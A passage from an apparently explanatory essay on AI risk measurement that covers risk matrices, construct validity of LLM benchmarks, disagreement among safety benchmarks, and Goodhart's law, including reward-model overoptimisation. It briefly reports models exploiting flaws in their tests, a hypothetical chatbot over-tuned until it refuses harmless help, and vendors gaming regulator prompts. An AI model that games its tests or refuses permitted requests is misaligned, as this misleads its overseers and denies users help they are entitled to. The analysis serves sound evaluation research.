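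Risk matrices do worst when severe events are rare and mild events are common. Suppose a two-by-two matrix with cut-offs at one half rates a risk "low" if both probability and loss are low and "medium" if only one of them is, and that probability and loss always add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.65 and loss 0.10 rates "medium" and has an expected loss of 0.065. A risk with probability 0.40 and loss 0.35 rates "low" and has an expected loss of 0.14. Under this assumption, every "medium" risk has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one, so the matrix puts all such pairs in the wrong order. A coin toss would order about half of them correctly, which is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

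Where people have worked to prevent disasters, severe hazards are usually rare and minor ones common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) therefore tested Cox's criticism on real hazards in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* They rated twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood, using criteria adapted from Britain's National Health Service. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, close to the pattern Cox had warned about. The "low" category covered risks from 0.003 to 3 on their scale, a thousandfold range. But the matrix still put the infections in roughly the right order. Epstein-Barr virus, with a risk of 90, rated "medium", and every infection in the "low" category had a smaller risk. The researchers could produce a reversal only with hypothetical hazards extrapolated from the real ones.

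They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Twelve infections are a small sample, and the researchers chose the severity values themselves, in powers of ten. Still, the result suggests that a matrix can work when risks differ by large factors. It is least reliable for choosing between risks of similar size, which are the ones people are most likely to argue about.

### Figures without their uncertainty

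A rating of "medium" looks the same whether it rests on ten years of accident records or on a guess. If an expert thinks the probability of an event could be anywhere from 5 to 60 per cent, no single cell covers that range in a matrix with cut-offs at one third and two thirds, so the expert has to pick one cell. Krisper points out that the expert's uncertainty then disappears from every later step.

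Precise numbers can have the same fault. Suppose a second chatbot gives 28 harmful answers to the same 1,000 prompts. A league table would rank it below the first, at 2.8 per cent against 2 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 2.1 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the ranking. Piorkowski and colleagues compare this to newspapers reporting that one candidate is beating another when the gap in the opinion polls is within the margin of error.

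The uncertainty around a best estimate can matter even when the estimate is correct. If an insurer has good records for one risk and only a guess for another, and puts both at 1 per cent, it may sensibly charge the same for each today, but it should still spend its research budget on the second.

### Narrow definitions in 445 benchmarks

An evaluator can add confidence intervals and results by topic to an existing test. A narrow definition of what the test measures is harder to correct, because the test never collected the missing information. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how benchmark developers define what they measure. It shares its main title with the paper by Rismani and colleagues on AI ethics.

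Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model excluded all but 522. A team of 29 experts read those 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, they recorded how its developers had defined the construct, chosen the test items, scored the answers and justified their claims.

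About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they measured. Of those definitions, 47.8 per cent were of concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Of all the papers, 61.2 per cent measured a composite of several abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers measure each part of a composite separately where they can, since a single total doesn't show which part a model is bad at.

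Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-life tasks, and 12.3 per cent took their items only from easily available data. Relying on such data can unintentionally narrow what a benchmark measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on them and still fail with larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

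Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. The second figure includes even papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

The review also has weaknesses. It leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which may be better or worse than those it covers. Most papers had only one main reader. When two people independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but only very large errors could turn 16 per cent into a majority.

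A narrow benchmark can be good if people describe it narrowly. Bean and colleagues judge that the GSM8K benchmark is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are more doubtful that its score measures logical reasoning.

### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

Bean and colleagues studied what developers wrote about their benchmarks. Another way to find out what a benchmark measures is to check which other benchmarks give similar results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen were meant to measure capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were meant to measure aspects of safety, such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. Developers described what they meant to measure in many ways, so the researchers grouped similar descriptions under eleven labels.

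They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely better than the median model, so the rankings carried little information. On the other four, the rankings seemed to depend on whether models answered in the required format. The prompt for one of these, bAbI, asked for a one-word answer, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed a two-word route such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction could not answer these correctly, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. This left 48 benchmarks for the main analysis.

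Desai and colleagues compared the benchmarks by *rank correlation*. They ranked the models from best to worst on each benchmark, then calculated how closely any two rankings agreed. The result is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is exactly reversed and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Ranks can be compared across tests with different scoring systems, but they discard how far apart the models' scores are.

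The researchers looked for two patterns, adapted from the convergent and discriminant evidence that psychologists use. *Convergence* means that benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly. *Discrimination* means that benchmarks with different labels agree less than those that share one. If "bias" is a single property and the benchmarks measure it well, bias benchmarks should agree with each other more than with tests of reasoning.

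Capability benchmarks with the same label tended to agree, but safety benchmarks often did not. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, many correlations were close to zero or negative. A buyer who chose the least biased model on one benchmark could therefore find that it ranked near the bottom on another.

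The researchers checked this against the models' answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether estimating a separate ability for each benchmark predicted a model's held-out answers better than estimating one shared ability. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction, using separate abilities improved predictions by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for such pairs of safety benchmarks. Both gains are small, but they are consistent with the rankings.

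The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with one another, so these benchmarks may not be measuring two different things. Some safety benchmarks also tracked general capability more closely than they tracked other tests with the same label.

Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests had an average correlation of −0.42 with tests of whether it avoids refusing harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the first kind of test and none on the second. Averaging the two would give it the same score as a model that answered everything, though the difference would matter to a school or a research laboratory choosing between them.

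### How the scoring format affects the result

Benchmarks agree partly because of how they ask and mark their questions. Desai and colleagues used the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal to estimate how well a shared concept label and a shared format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. The formats were multiple-choice questions, free answers that had to match a set text, and free answers marked by another language model. Format was about twice as strong a predictor as concept, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138.

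Tests of bias showed a similar pattern. If they measured bias against women and bias against racial minorities as separate properties, two gender tests from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between parts of the same benchmark than between different benchmarks' tests for the same group.

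The influence of format is not necessarily all error. A multiple-choice question may test whether a model recognises a harmful request, while a free answer shows what it does with one, and those could be different properties. Format and concept are also hard to separate in this comparison, because the tests marked by language models were mainly refusal tests. One of the few exceptions was a multiple-choice test of refusal, and its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests. This fits the researchers' explanation but comes from only one benchmark.

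### BBQ and the question about the gym

BBQ, which its developers present as a test of social bias, shows how a score can come to measure something else. In one example from Desai and colleagues, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. It can choose John, Maria or "not answerable". The correct answer is "not answerable" because the text doesn't say who is strong.

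A model might choose John because it associates strength with men, or because it hasn't noticed that the information is missing. A model that shares the stereotype but reads carefully might answer 90 of 100 such questions correctly and give the stereotyped answer to the other 10. A model that has no stereotypes but reads so badly that it picks at random would get about 33 right, and its mistakes would go about equally in both directions. Accuracy would rank the first model far above the second on a test of bias, even though all the first model's mistakes follow the stereotype.

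The rankings fit this explanation. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The method doesn't always lead to a new label. When Desai and colleagues tried it on a test of excessive refusal, the results strongly favoured the original one.

BBQ also has a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often. According to Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ was the only bias benchmark result that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Careful reading protects against stereotyped answers on questions like the one about the gym, where the model can choose "not answerable", but a user who asks for a story about a strong person doesn't offer that option.

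### What weak agreement implies

Desai and colleagues warn against concluding that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because safety concepts may have several dimensions and a test of one need not agree with a test of another. Their example is the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up ratings for five signs, including heart rate and breathing. The total can be useful even if the signs aren't correlated.

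The comparison with the Apgar score is fair, but it does little to justify relying on one safety benchmark. The Apgar score combines several signs, so a doctor who measured only heart rate would not have one. If bias has several dimensions, a developer who reports one bias benchmark has measured only one of them. If bias has a single dimension, at least some of the benchmarks that disagree must be measuring it poorly. In either case, one benchmark cannot substitute for the others. A composite score would avoid this problem only if someone could explain the choice of its parts and their weights, as doctors can for the Apgar score.

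Differences in general ability may instead explain some of the findings. Better models tend to do better at nearly everything, and the researchers did not control for this before comparing labels. Reasoning and knowledge could therefore be separate properties that look like one because they usually improve together. General ability does less to explain why safety benchmarks disagree.

Eight of the nine main results that Desai and colleagues report held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released later. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models, at 0.38 compared with 0.21 among the older ones.

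### The case for simple numbers

People who have to choose between AI systems can't read every answer each system gives, and without a score they would probably rely on reputation or what the seller tells them. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM argue that AI risk assessment needs more numbers. They consider an organisation that bought a model and cannot ask its developers how they made it. The organisation can still run standard tests and compare the results with those for other models.

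Numbers also make it easier to hold someone to account. US law limits how much electricity a refrigerator of a given size may use in a year, and an inspector can check whether a manufacturer has complied. A promise to make "responsible" refrigerators would be harder to enforce. But a measure also needs a limit. Piorkowski and colleagues mention a New York City law that requires employers to have their hiring software tested for bias but sets no threshold the software must meet.

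Consistency may be the best argument for computed risk scores. Krisper describes research which found that people avoid the ends of a rating scale and give different answers to the same question from one day to the next. A fixed rule applied to fixed data gives the same result whoever applies it. This also favours computed scores over risk matrices, where someone has to choose the row and the column. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard, according to which matrices are quick and easy to use but ratings tend to vary significantly between raters.

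Krisper criticises risk matrices but wants more quantification. He proposes that analysts estimate a range for each probability and loss, simulate many possible outcomes, and draw a curve that shows how likely each size of loss is. Multiplying probability by loss gives the same score to a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 injuries and a 50 per cent chance of 20, but the curves would show that only the first could injure more than 20 people. Such a curve is only as good as the estimates behind it, and for a new kind of AI system these may be little better than guesses. But the method at least lets readers see and dispute them.

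These arguments support measuring risk by fixed rules more than they support using a single number. An inspector could check five limits almost as easily as one. A single number is needed mainly to rank systems when none is best on every measure, which is also when the choice of weights matters most.

### When little is lost

If one system is at least as good as another on every measure and better on some, any sensible weighting ranks it first, so an average loses nothing the buyer needs. Simplification is also fairly safe when the parts of a construct rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks mostly agree even when their labels differ, so a single score for general capability probably loses less than a single score for safety.

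A coarse category can be good enough for deciding which risks to examine first, as long as someone then examines them. Piorkowski and colleagues see a similar use for a summary score when an organisation has too few people to examine all its models. But an organisation may never examine a risk that a matrix has wrongly rated "low".

When a score involves a trade-off, a buyer can work out which weights would change the ranking. Suppose one system gets 80 for privacy and 60 for fairness, and another gets 70 and 65. The first has the higher weighted average as long as fairness gets less than two thirds of the weight. Two buyers who both give fairness half the weight or less will therefore rank the systems the same way, even if they disagree about the exact weights.

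## Goodhart's law: how a proxy fails when it becomes a target

A score that leaves something out can still be a fair guide while people only record it. It often starts to mislead when a developer trains a system to raise it, or when a buyer picks whichever system scores highest. Goodhart's law, which began as a joke about monetary policy, is the observation that a proxy tends to lose its link to the goal once people use it as a target.

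### Origins in economics, social research and university audits

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, which they hoped would be easier to manage. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and a property boom could explain some of this, but that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

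Goodhart told a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He meant this as a throwaway line, based on a few observations and no deeper analysis, and did not expect people to use it seriously. He later gave two reasons why it might hold. People whose behaviour a target is supposed to control have an incentive to change what they do to meet it. The authorities who set the target also like to report success, so they may overlook manipulation when they see it.

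The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view in the 1970s while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (as quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In one of his examples, police forces had to show they were solving crimes, and a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed. This distorted both the crime figures and the sentencing.

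The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in an article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more it is expected of them. A year earlier, Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Both versions allow no exceptions, whereas Goodhart described only a tendency. This makes them easier to remember but false, because some measures remain good after becoming targets.

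### Four ways to break the link

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants by how the collapse happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart can occur whenever someone picks the option with the best score on a noisy measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a chatbot on 1,000 prompts each, and every version has a true harmful-answer rate of 2 per cent. By luck alone, the best-scoring version will probably give only about 12 harmful answers. The developer will then report a rate of 1.2 per cent, which is too low even though nobody cheated or marked an answer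 wrongly.

In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes a system outside the range in which anyone has observed the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its readings no longer track damage as they usually do. Among ordinary chatbots, those that refuse more requests may well be safer, but a developer who keeps raising the refusal rate will end up with a chatbot that won't tell a parent how to treat a burn. Sometimes the link fails because the original observers fitted too simple a curve to too few cases, and in other cases they were right about the range they studied but things work differently beyond it.

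*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a correlation between a proxy and a goal without the right causal path between them. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes this as a case where changing the proxy may fail to change the goal. For example, AI companies that publish long safety reports might have fewer accidents because careful engineers write more. A law requiring 200-page reports would make reports longer without making engineers more careful. This can happen even if the regulator has misunderstood nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who chooses windmill sites by wind speed and builds so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind.

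*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. A vendor that learns which prompts a regulator uses can train its chatbot to answer those safely and neglect the rest. An incentive can also create the problem it was supposed to solve. Manheim and Garrabrant retell, with some caution about its truth, a story in which the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras. A company that pays testers for each dangerous answer they find may likewise receive many rewordings of one request.

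The variants often occur together, and an adversary usually works by causing or worsening one of the other variants. Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal variants, so a buyer can cause them just by choosing from a league table. The causal variant requires someone to change the system or its surroundings. Gaming falls mainly under the adversarial variant.

### The regressional case in numbers

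Suppose a system's safety score is *M* = *G* + *N*, where *G* is its true safety and *N* is noise. Higher numbers are better. *G* and *N* are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A buyer chooses a system with a score of 3, which puts it in roughly the top 1.7% of all systems. How safe should the buyer expect it to be?

Because *G* and *N* have the same distribution, their expected values are equal. These must add up to 3, so each is 1.5, and half of the high score is expected to be luck.

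We can also calculate how uncertain this estimate is. Given the score, the probability density of a true safety *g* is proportional to exp(−*g*²/2) × exp(−(3 − *g*)²/2). Completing the square gives a constant times exp(−(*g* − 1.5)²), so *g* has a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance ½. There is a 95 per cent chance that the system's true safety lies between about 0.1 and 2.9.

If the variances differ but the means are still zero, the expected goal is the score multiplied by Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*N*)). With a goal variance of 1 and a noise variance of ¼, a score of 3 implies an expected safety of 2.4. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a version of this formula that also covers noise confined to a narrow range.

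The noise in this example averages zero over all systems, so the score is unbiased and overstates safety only for systems picked because they scored well. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule shows how far to mark the score down. The correction can change which system a buyer should choose. Suppose one system scores 3 on a short test with a noise variance of 1, and another scores 2 on a longer test with a noise variance of ¼. Their expected values are 1.5 and 1.6, so the system with the lower score is the better choice. The correction removes the average overstatement, but it can't recover the information hidden by the noise, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this variant.

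With normal noise, a higher score still means a safer system on average. A buyer who insists on a score of 4 instead of 3 gets an expected safety of 2 instead of 1.5. Optimising the proxy is wasteful in this case but does no harm.

### What heavy-tailed errors change

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. Adult heights have a light tail, so nobody is three times as tall as the average. Wealth has a heavy tail, and some people have many thousands of times the average. Errors in a test can have a light tail if they come from many small marking mistakes, or a heavy tail if a bug occasionally marks every answer as safe.

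The noise in the example above could instead have the density 2/(π(1 + *x*²)²) for an error of size *x*. Its mean would still be zero and its variance would still be 1, but very large errors would be much more common.

| Score | Expected safety with normal noise | Expected safety with heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

At a score of 3, both kinds of noise lead to about the same estimate of a system's safety, so a developer who looked only at such scores would see no difference. At a score of 10, the most likely explanation under normal noise is a very safe system that was also very lucky. If the noise is heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation is instead an ordinary system and one enormous error, so the buyer would do better with the system that scored 3.

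El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove several general results of this kind. They call the law *weak* when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. If the goal has an upper limit and the noise is exponential, the goal improves at first and then stays level however high the score goes. If the noise instead follows a heavier-tailed power law, the goal improves and then falls back to what a random choice would give. If both goal and noise have heavy tails, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, a very high score is an excellent guide because it usually means the system is extremely good.

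They also estimate how selective a buyer can safely be when errors may have heavy tails. If the correlation between score and goal is 0.9, choosing from less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. To choose safely from the top 1 per cent, a buyer would need a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are a rule of thumb for a bad case, and if the goal also has a heavy tail, a buyer may be able to be much more selective before the choice becomes counterproductive. Still, few people who pick the best of several hundred AI systems could claim a correlation close to 0.99995.

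In a small simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how large the loss can be. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes gradually shift towards what it has already shown. The measure of the user's satisfaction is accurate except that it underestimates the strength of this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the program, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Most people would find that reassuring, but the version with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. The researchers call the example suggestive, not compelling.

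### When optimising a proxy stays harmless

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes four outcomes as the score rises without limit. With no Goodhart effect, the score stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum. In the *benign* case, score and goal stop being correlated among the top scorers, but the goal still approaches its maximum. In the *weak* case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the *strong* case it falls to its minimum. The earlier 2024 paper defined "strong" differently. It used the term for a limited goal with power-law noise, because optimisation eventually does harm. The new definitions call that case "weak" because the goal ends up at its average, not its minimum.

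Normal noise is benign under these definitions. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that it can stay benign even if the errors depend on the goal. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the noise and *c* is their covariance, the expected goal at high scores is roughly the score times (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*). The covariance is negative if errors tend to raise the scores of bad systems. The expected goal still rises with the score as long as *a* + *c* is positive. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the noise, which guarantees this.

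The condition can fail, for example if graders without expert knowledge overlook the most sophisticated dangerous answers and so overrate the most dangerous systems. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, and a higher score means a less safe system. But *a* + *c* is also the covariance between score and goal across all systems, so in this example the measure was invalid before anyone selected on it, because score and goal already moved in opposite directions.

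Dependence between the noise and the goal matters more when the noise has a heavy tail. In one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi study, the noise tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, and selecting for a high score drives the goal towards zero. Unexpectedly, the goal falls faster when the tail of the noise is lighter. A heavy tail is therefore a warning sign, but the danger can't be judged from the tail's weight alone.

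These results suggest that a proxy can safely serve as a target if its errors have lighter tails than the goal, or at least tails as light as those of a normal distribution, and are not largest for the worst systems. It can also be safe if people optimise only mildly and stop while the goal is still improving. Neither condition is enough if the link between proxy and goal changes at high scores, if an intervention raises the score without affecting the goal, or if someone gains from the score alone. The condition on tails is also hard to check. Very large errors are rare, so a sample of ordinary systems may contain none, and a buyer may first encounter one in the top-ranked system.

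### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues measured how a proxy fails when it becomes a target. Developers often improve a chatbot with a *reward model*, a second language model that they train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then optimise the chatbot's answers for a high score from the reward model. To check whether people really like those answers, the developers would have to keep asking them, which is expensive.

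The researchers avoided this expense by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for checking. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the chatbot's answers.

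They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In *reinforcement learning*, training makes the chatbot itself more likely to write answers with high proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the optimised chatbot's answers differ from those of the original. With *d* for its square root, the gold score was close to

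- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and
- *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly the decline sets in. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The second peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. The researchers chose the first formula using results for *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it with *n* up to 60,000, which makes it more credible than a curve merely fitted to existing results.

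Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. The researchers also penalised the chatbot for moving away from its original answers, a common precaution. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score for a given distance. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

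Regressional Goodhart with normal noise can't produce such a fall, because it only makes the goal rise more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when answers are already far too long. In other experiments, they had seen optimised chatbots write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of noise could also explain the fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have since made this more plausible by proving that heavy-tailed noise can produce a rise and fall even if the link between score and goal never changes.

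Later theory has added to the doubts about the penalty. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof by Kwa and colleagues that, when the reward has a heavy tail, there is always a possible chatbot with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training will produce such a chatbot.

The experiment used models from the GPT-3 series. The gold model stood in for people, so the experiment did not measure any gap between its scores and what people want. It did not measure risk either, because the gold score represented general preference. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Some newer models have exploited flaws in their tests. The shape of the curves is therefore better evidence than their constants, and a developer who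 reports a falling rate of harmful answers has no formula for calculating whether the peak has passed.

### Which of NIST's warnings need an optimiser

A Goodhart failure occurs when a score that was a fair guide becomes misleading only because people chose, trained or rewarded something based on it. If the score would have misled people even without that pressure, there was a validity failure from the start.

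On this test, gaming is a Goodhart failure. Campbell described a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. He thought such tests might well be valuable indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence. The questions stopped being a useful measure once the contractors had a reason to teach the answers.

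Oversimplification is a validity failure, and optimising for the simplified measure can widen the gap between what it counts and the actual harm. The company in the earlier example counts practical help in injuring someone but not false reassurance about symptoms. Suppose its chatbot gives 20 answers of the first kind and 10 of the second per 1,000. The company then trains the chatbot to be less explicit and more soothing, and the figures become 5 and 25. The official rate has fallen by three quarters, but there are still 30 harmful answers per 1,000, and the share the measure leaves out has risen from a third to five sixths. Developers can widen the gap this way without ever having thought about the uncounted harm, because they tend to work on what is counted.

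A measure that lacks nuance is also flawed before anyone optimises for it. Irrelevant factors already add noise to its scores, and selecting on those scores also selects for the noise. If an automatic grader scores short answers as safer, its scores will be slightly wrong for most chatbots and very wrong for one whose developers trained it to answer in three words.

Misplaced reliance and unequal effects can occur without anyone optimising for the measure. A driving licence misleads the minibus employer even if the applicant passed the test honestly, and a filter that misreads a dialect does so from its first day, before anyone has had time to adapt to it.

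Keeping a test secret helps only against gaming. A wider test can correct a validity failure, but developers may learn to pass that test too. Researchers can look for a validity failure before anyone uses the score, but to find a Goodhart failure they have to compare the score with the goal again after people have begun to act on the score.

### A mixed case

Real measures can fail in both ways, as the scores for American teachers probably did. An invented example makes it easier to see how much each failure contributes.

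Suppose an automatic grader detects 90 per cent of harmful answers in English and 50 per cent in Swahili. A chatbot gives 200 harmful answers per 10,000 in each language, so the grader counts 180 in English and 100 in Swahili. The chatbot seems much safer in Swahili, although the true rates are equal. This is a validity failure, because nobody has yet optimised the chatbot against the grader.

The developer now trains the chatbot against the grader. The training removes nine tenths of the harmful answers that the grader can recognise and none of the others. The grader then counts 18 of the 38 harmful answers that remain in English and 10 of the 110 that remain in Swahili. The share it finds in English has fallen from nine in ten to fewer than half, which is a Goodhart failure, and the share it finds in Swahili is now one in eleven.

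So the question can be used to classify each error in this case, but not the case as a whole. The original error about Swahili did not come from training, but it determined who would benefit most from the training. Secret prompts would not help, because the same grader would mark the answers. The developer needs a grader that understands Swahili and, for both languages, a second grader that was not used in training. Even with a flawed proxy as the target, true harm fell by 81 per cent in English and by 45 per cent in Swahili, so it would be wrong to call the training a failure.

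### Does the law cover every bad metric?

People now apply Goodhart's law to money supply, cobra bounties, exam grades and chatbots. Gao and colleagues, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang, even treat *overfitting*, where a statistical model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data, as a case of the law. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that wider use may have made the term ambiguous, and that their own categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. A critic could fairly say that a law applied to every bad metric doesn't explain why any particular one fails.

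The objection is right about much ordinary usage. Someone who calls a filter that ignores dialect an example of Goodhart's law will probably look for a person who has gamed it and find nobody. This is a good reason to keep the name for failures that appear or grow when people act on a measure. Defined this way, the law can be false, and the claim that a target always becomes a bad measure is false when the noise is normally distributed or the goal has a heavier tail than the errors.

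A stricter critic might exclude the regressional variant as well. In the example with normal noise, the rule "expect half the score" holds both before and after the buyer selects a system, so no regularity has collapsed in the sense of Goodhart's original remark. Manheim and Garrabrant include the variant because selecting for a proxy also selects for noise, and the gap between score and goal is larger among the highest scores. Either usage is defensible, but the regressional variant is easier to correct. A buyer who knows how noisy a test is can correct for it by simple calculation. If pressure has changed the relationship between score and goal, the buyer can no longer work out the correction from the old data, and someone has to measure the goal again.

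## How the interests of developers and institutions shape a metric

The people best placed to check a score against its goal often work for the organisation that benefits from the score. NIST touches on this when it calls the development of metrics "an institutional endeavor". A public comment on the second draft probably influenced its wording. In *Comments for 2nd draft of the NIST AI RMF*, Custis (2022) of the Partnership on AI asked for a warning about oversimplified metrics. She cited research which found that institutions may shape measures of impact to suit their own bureaucratic needs, and so leave out real harms. She also mentioned lost "critical nuance", gaming and unexpected responses to metrics, all of which reappear in NIST's list.

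In one of her examples, child welfare workers whose office tracks cases with a single algorithmic metric may game it because they struggle to get the system to allocate resources the way they think is right. This differs from the usual picture of gaming because the workers may be distorting the metric to help families.

### Choosing a measure, raising it and reporting it

A company can choose a measure because it is convenient, work to raise its score, or publish only the results it likes. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that measurement choices shape what qualifies as a risk, how severe it seems and how people judge the remedies. For example, a company that tests for insults because a free test exists will find insults, and may then spend its safety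 budget on them and neglect other risks without meaning to.

Selective reporting can mislead even if every published figure is correct. Suppose a company compares its chatbot with an equally safe rival on eight independent tests. It has a 219 in 256 chance, or about 86 per cent, of winning at least three of them by luck. It can then publish a table of three wins and leave out the other results.

Outsiders can catch this only if developers disclose enough. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites the 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over two releases. The fall suggests that outsiders have less information to check companies against, though it is not evidence that companies hide bad safety results in particular.

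It is hard to establish how much of this is deliberate. Branford and Kraft argue that most of the harm comes from individually defensible practices, but they also describe two cases that look worse. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the company's results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it then used to advertise its o3 model, and kept the arrangement secret until it released the model. It had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. LeCun's remark comes close to a confession. The FrontierMath arrangement gave OpenAI an opportunity to train on the test, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that it did.

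### Why honest effort leaves the unmeasured task

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) how a bonus can do damage without any dishonesty. In its simplest form, their argument runs:

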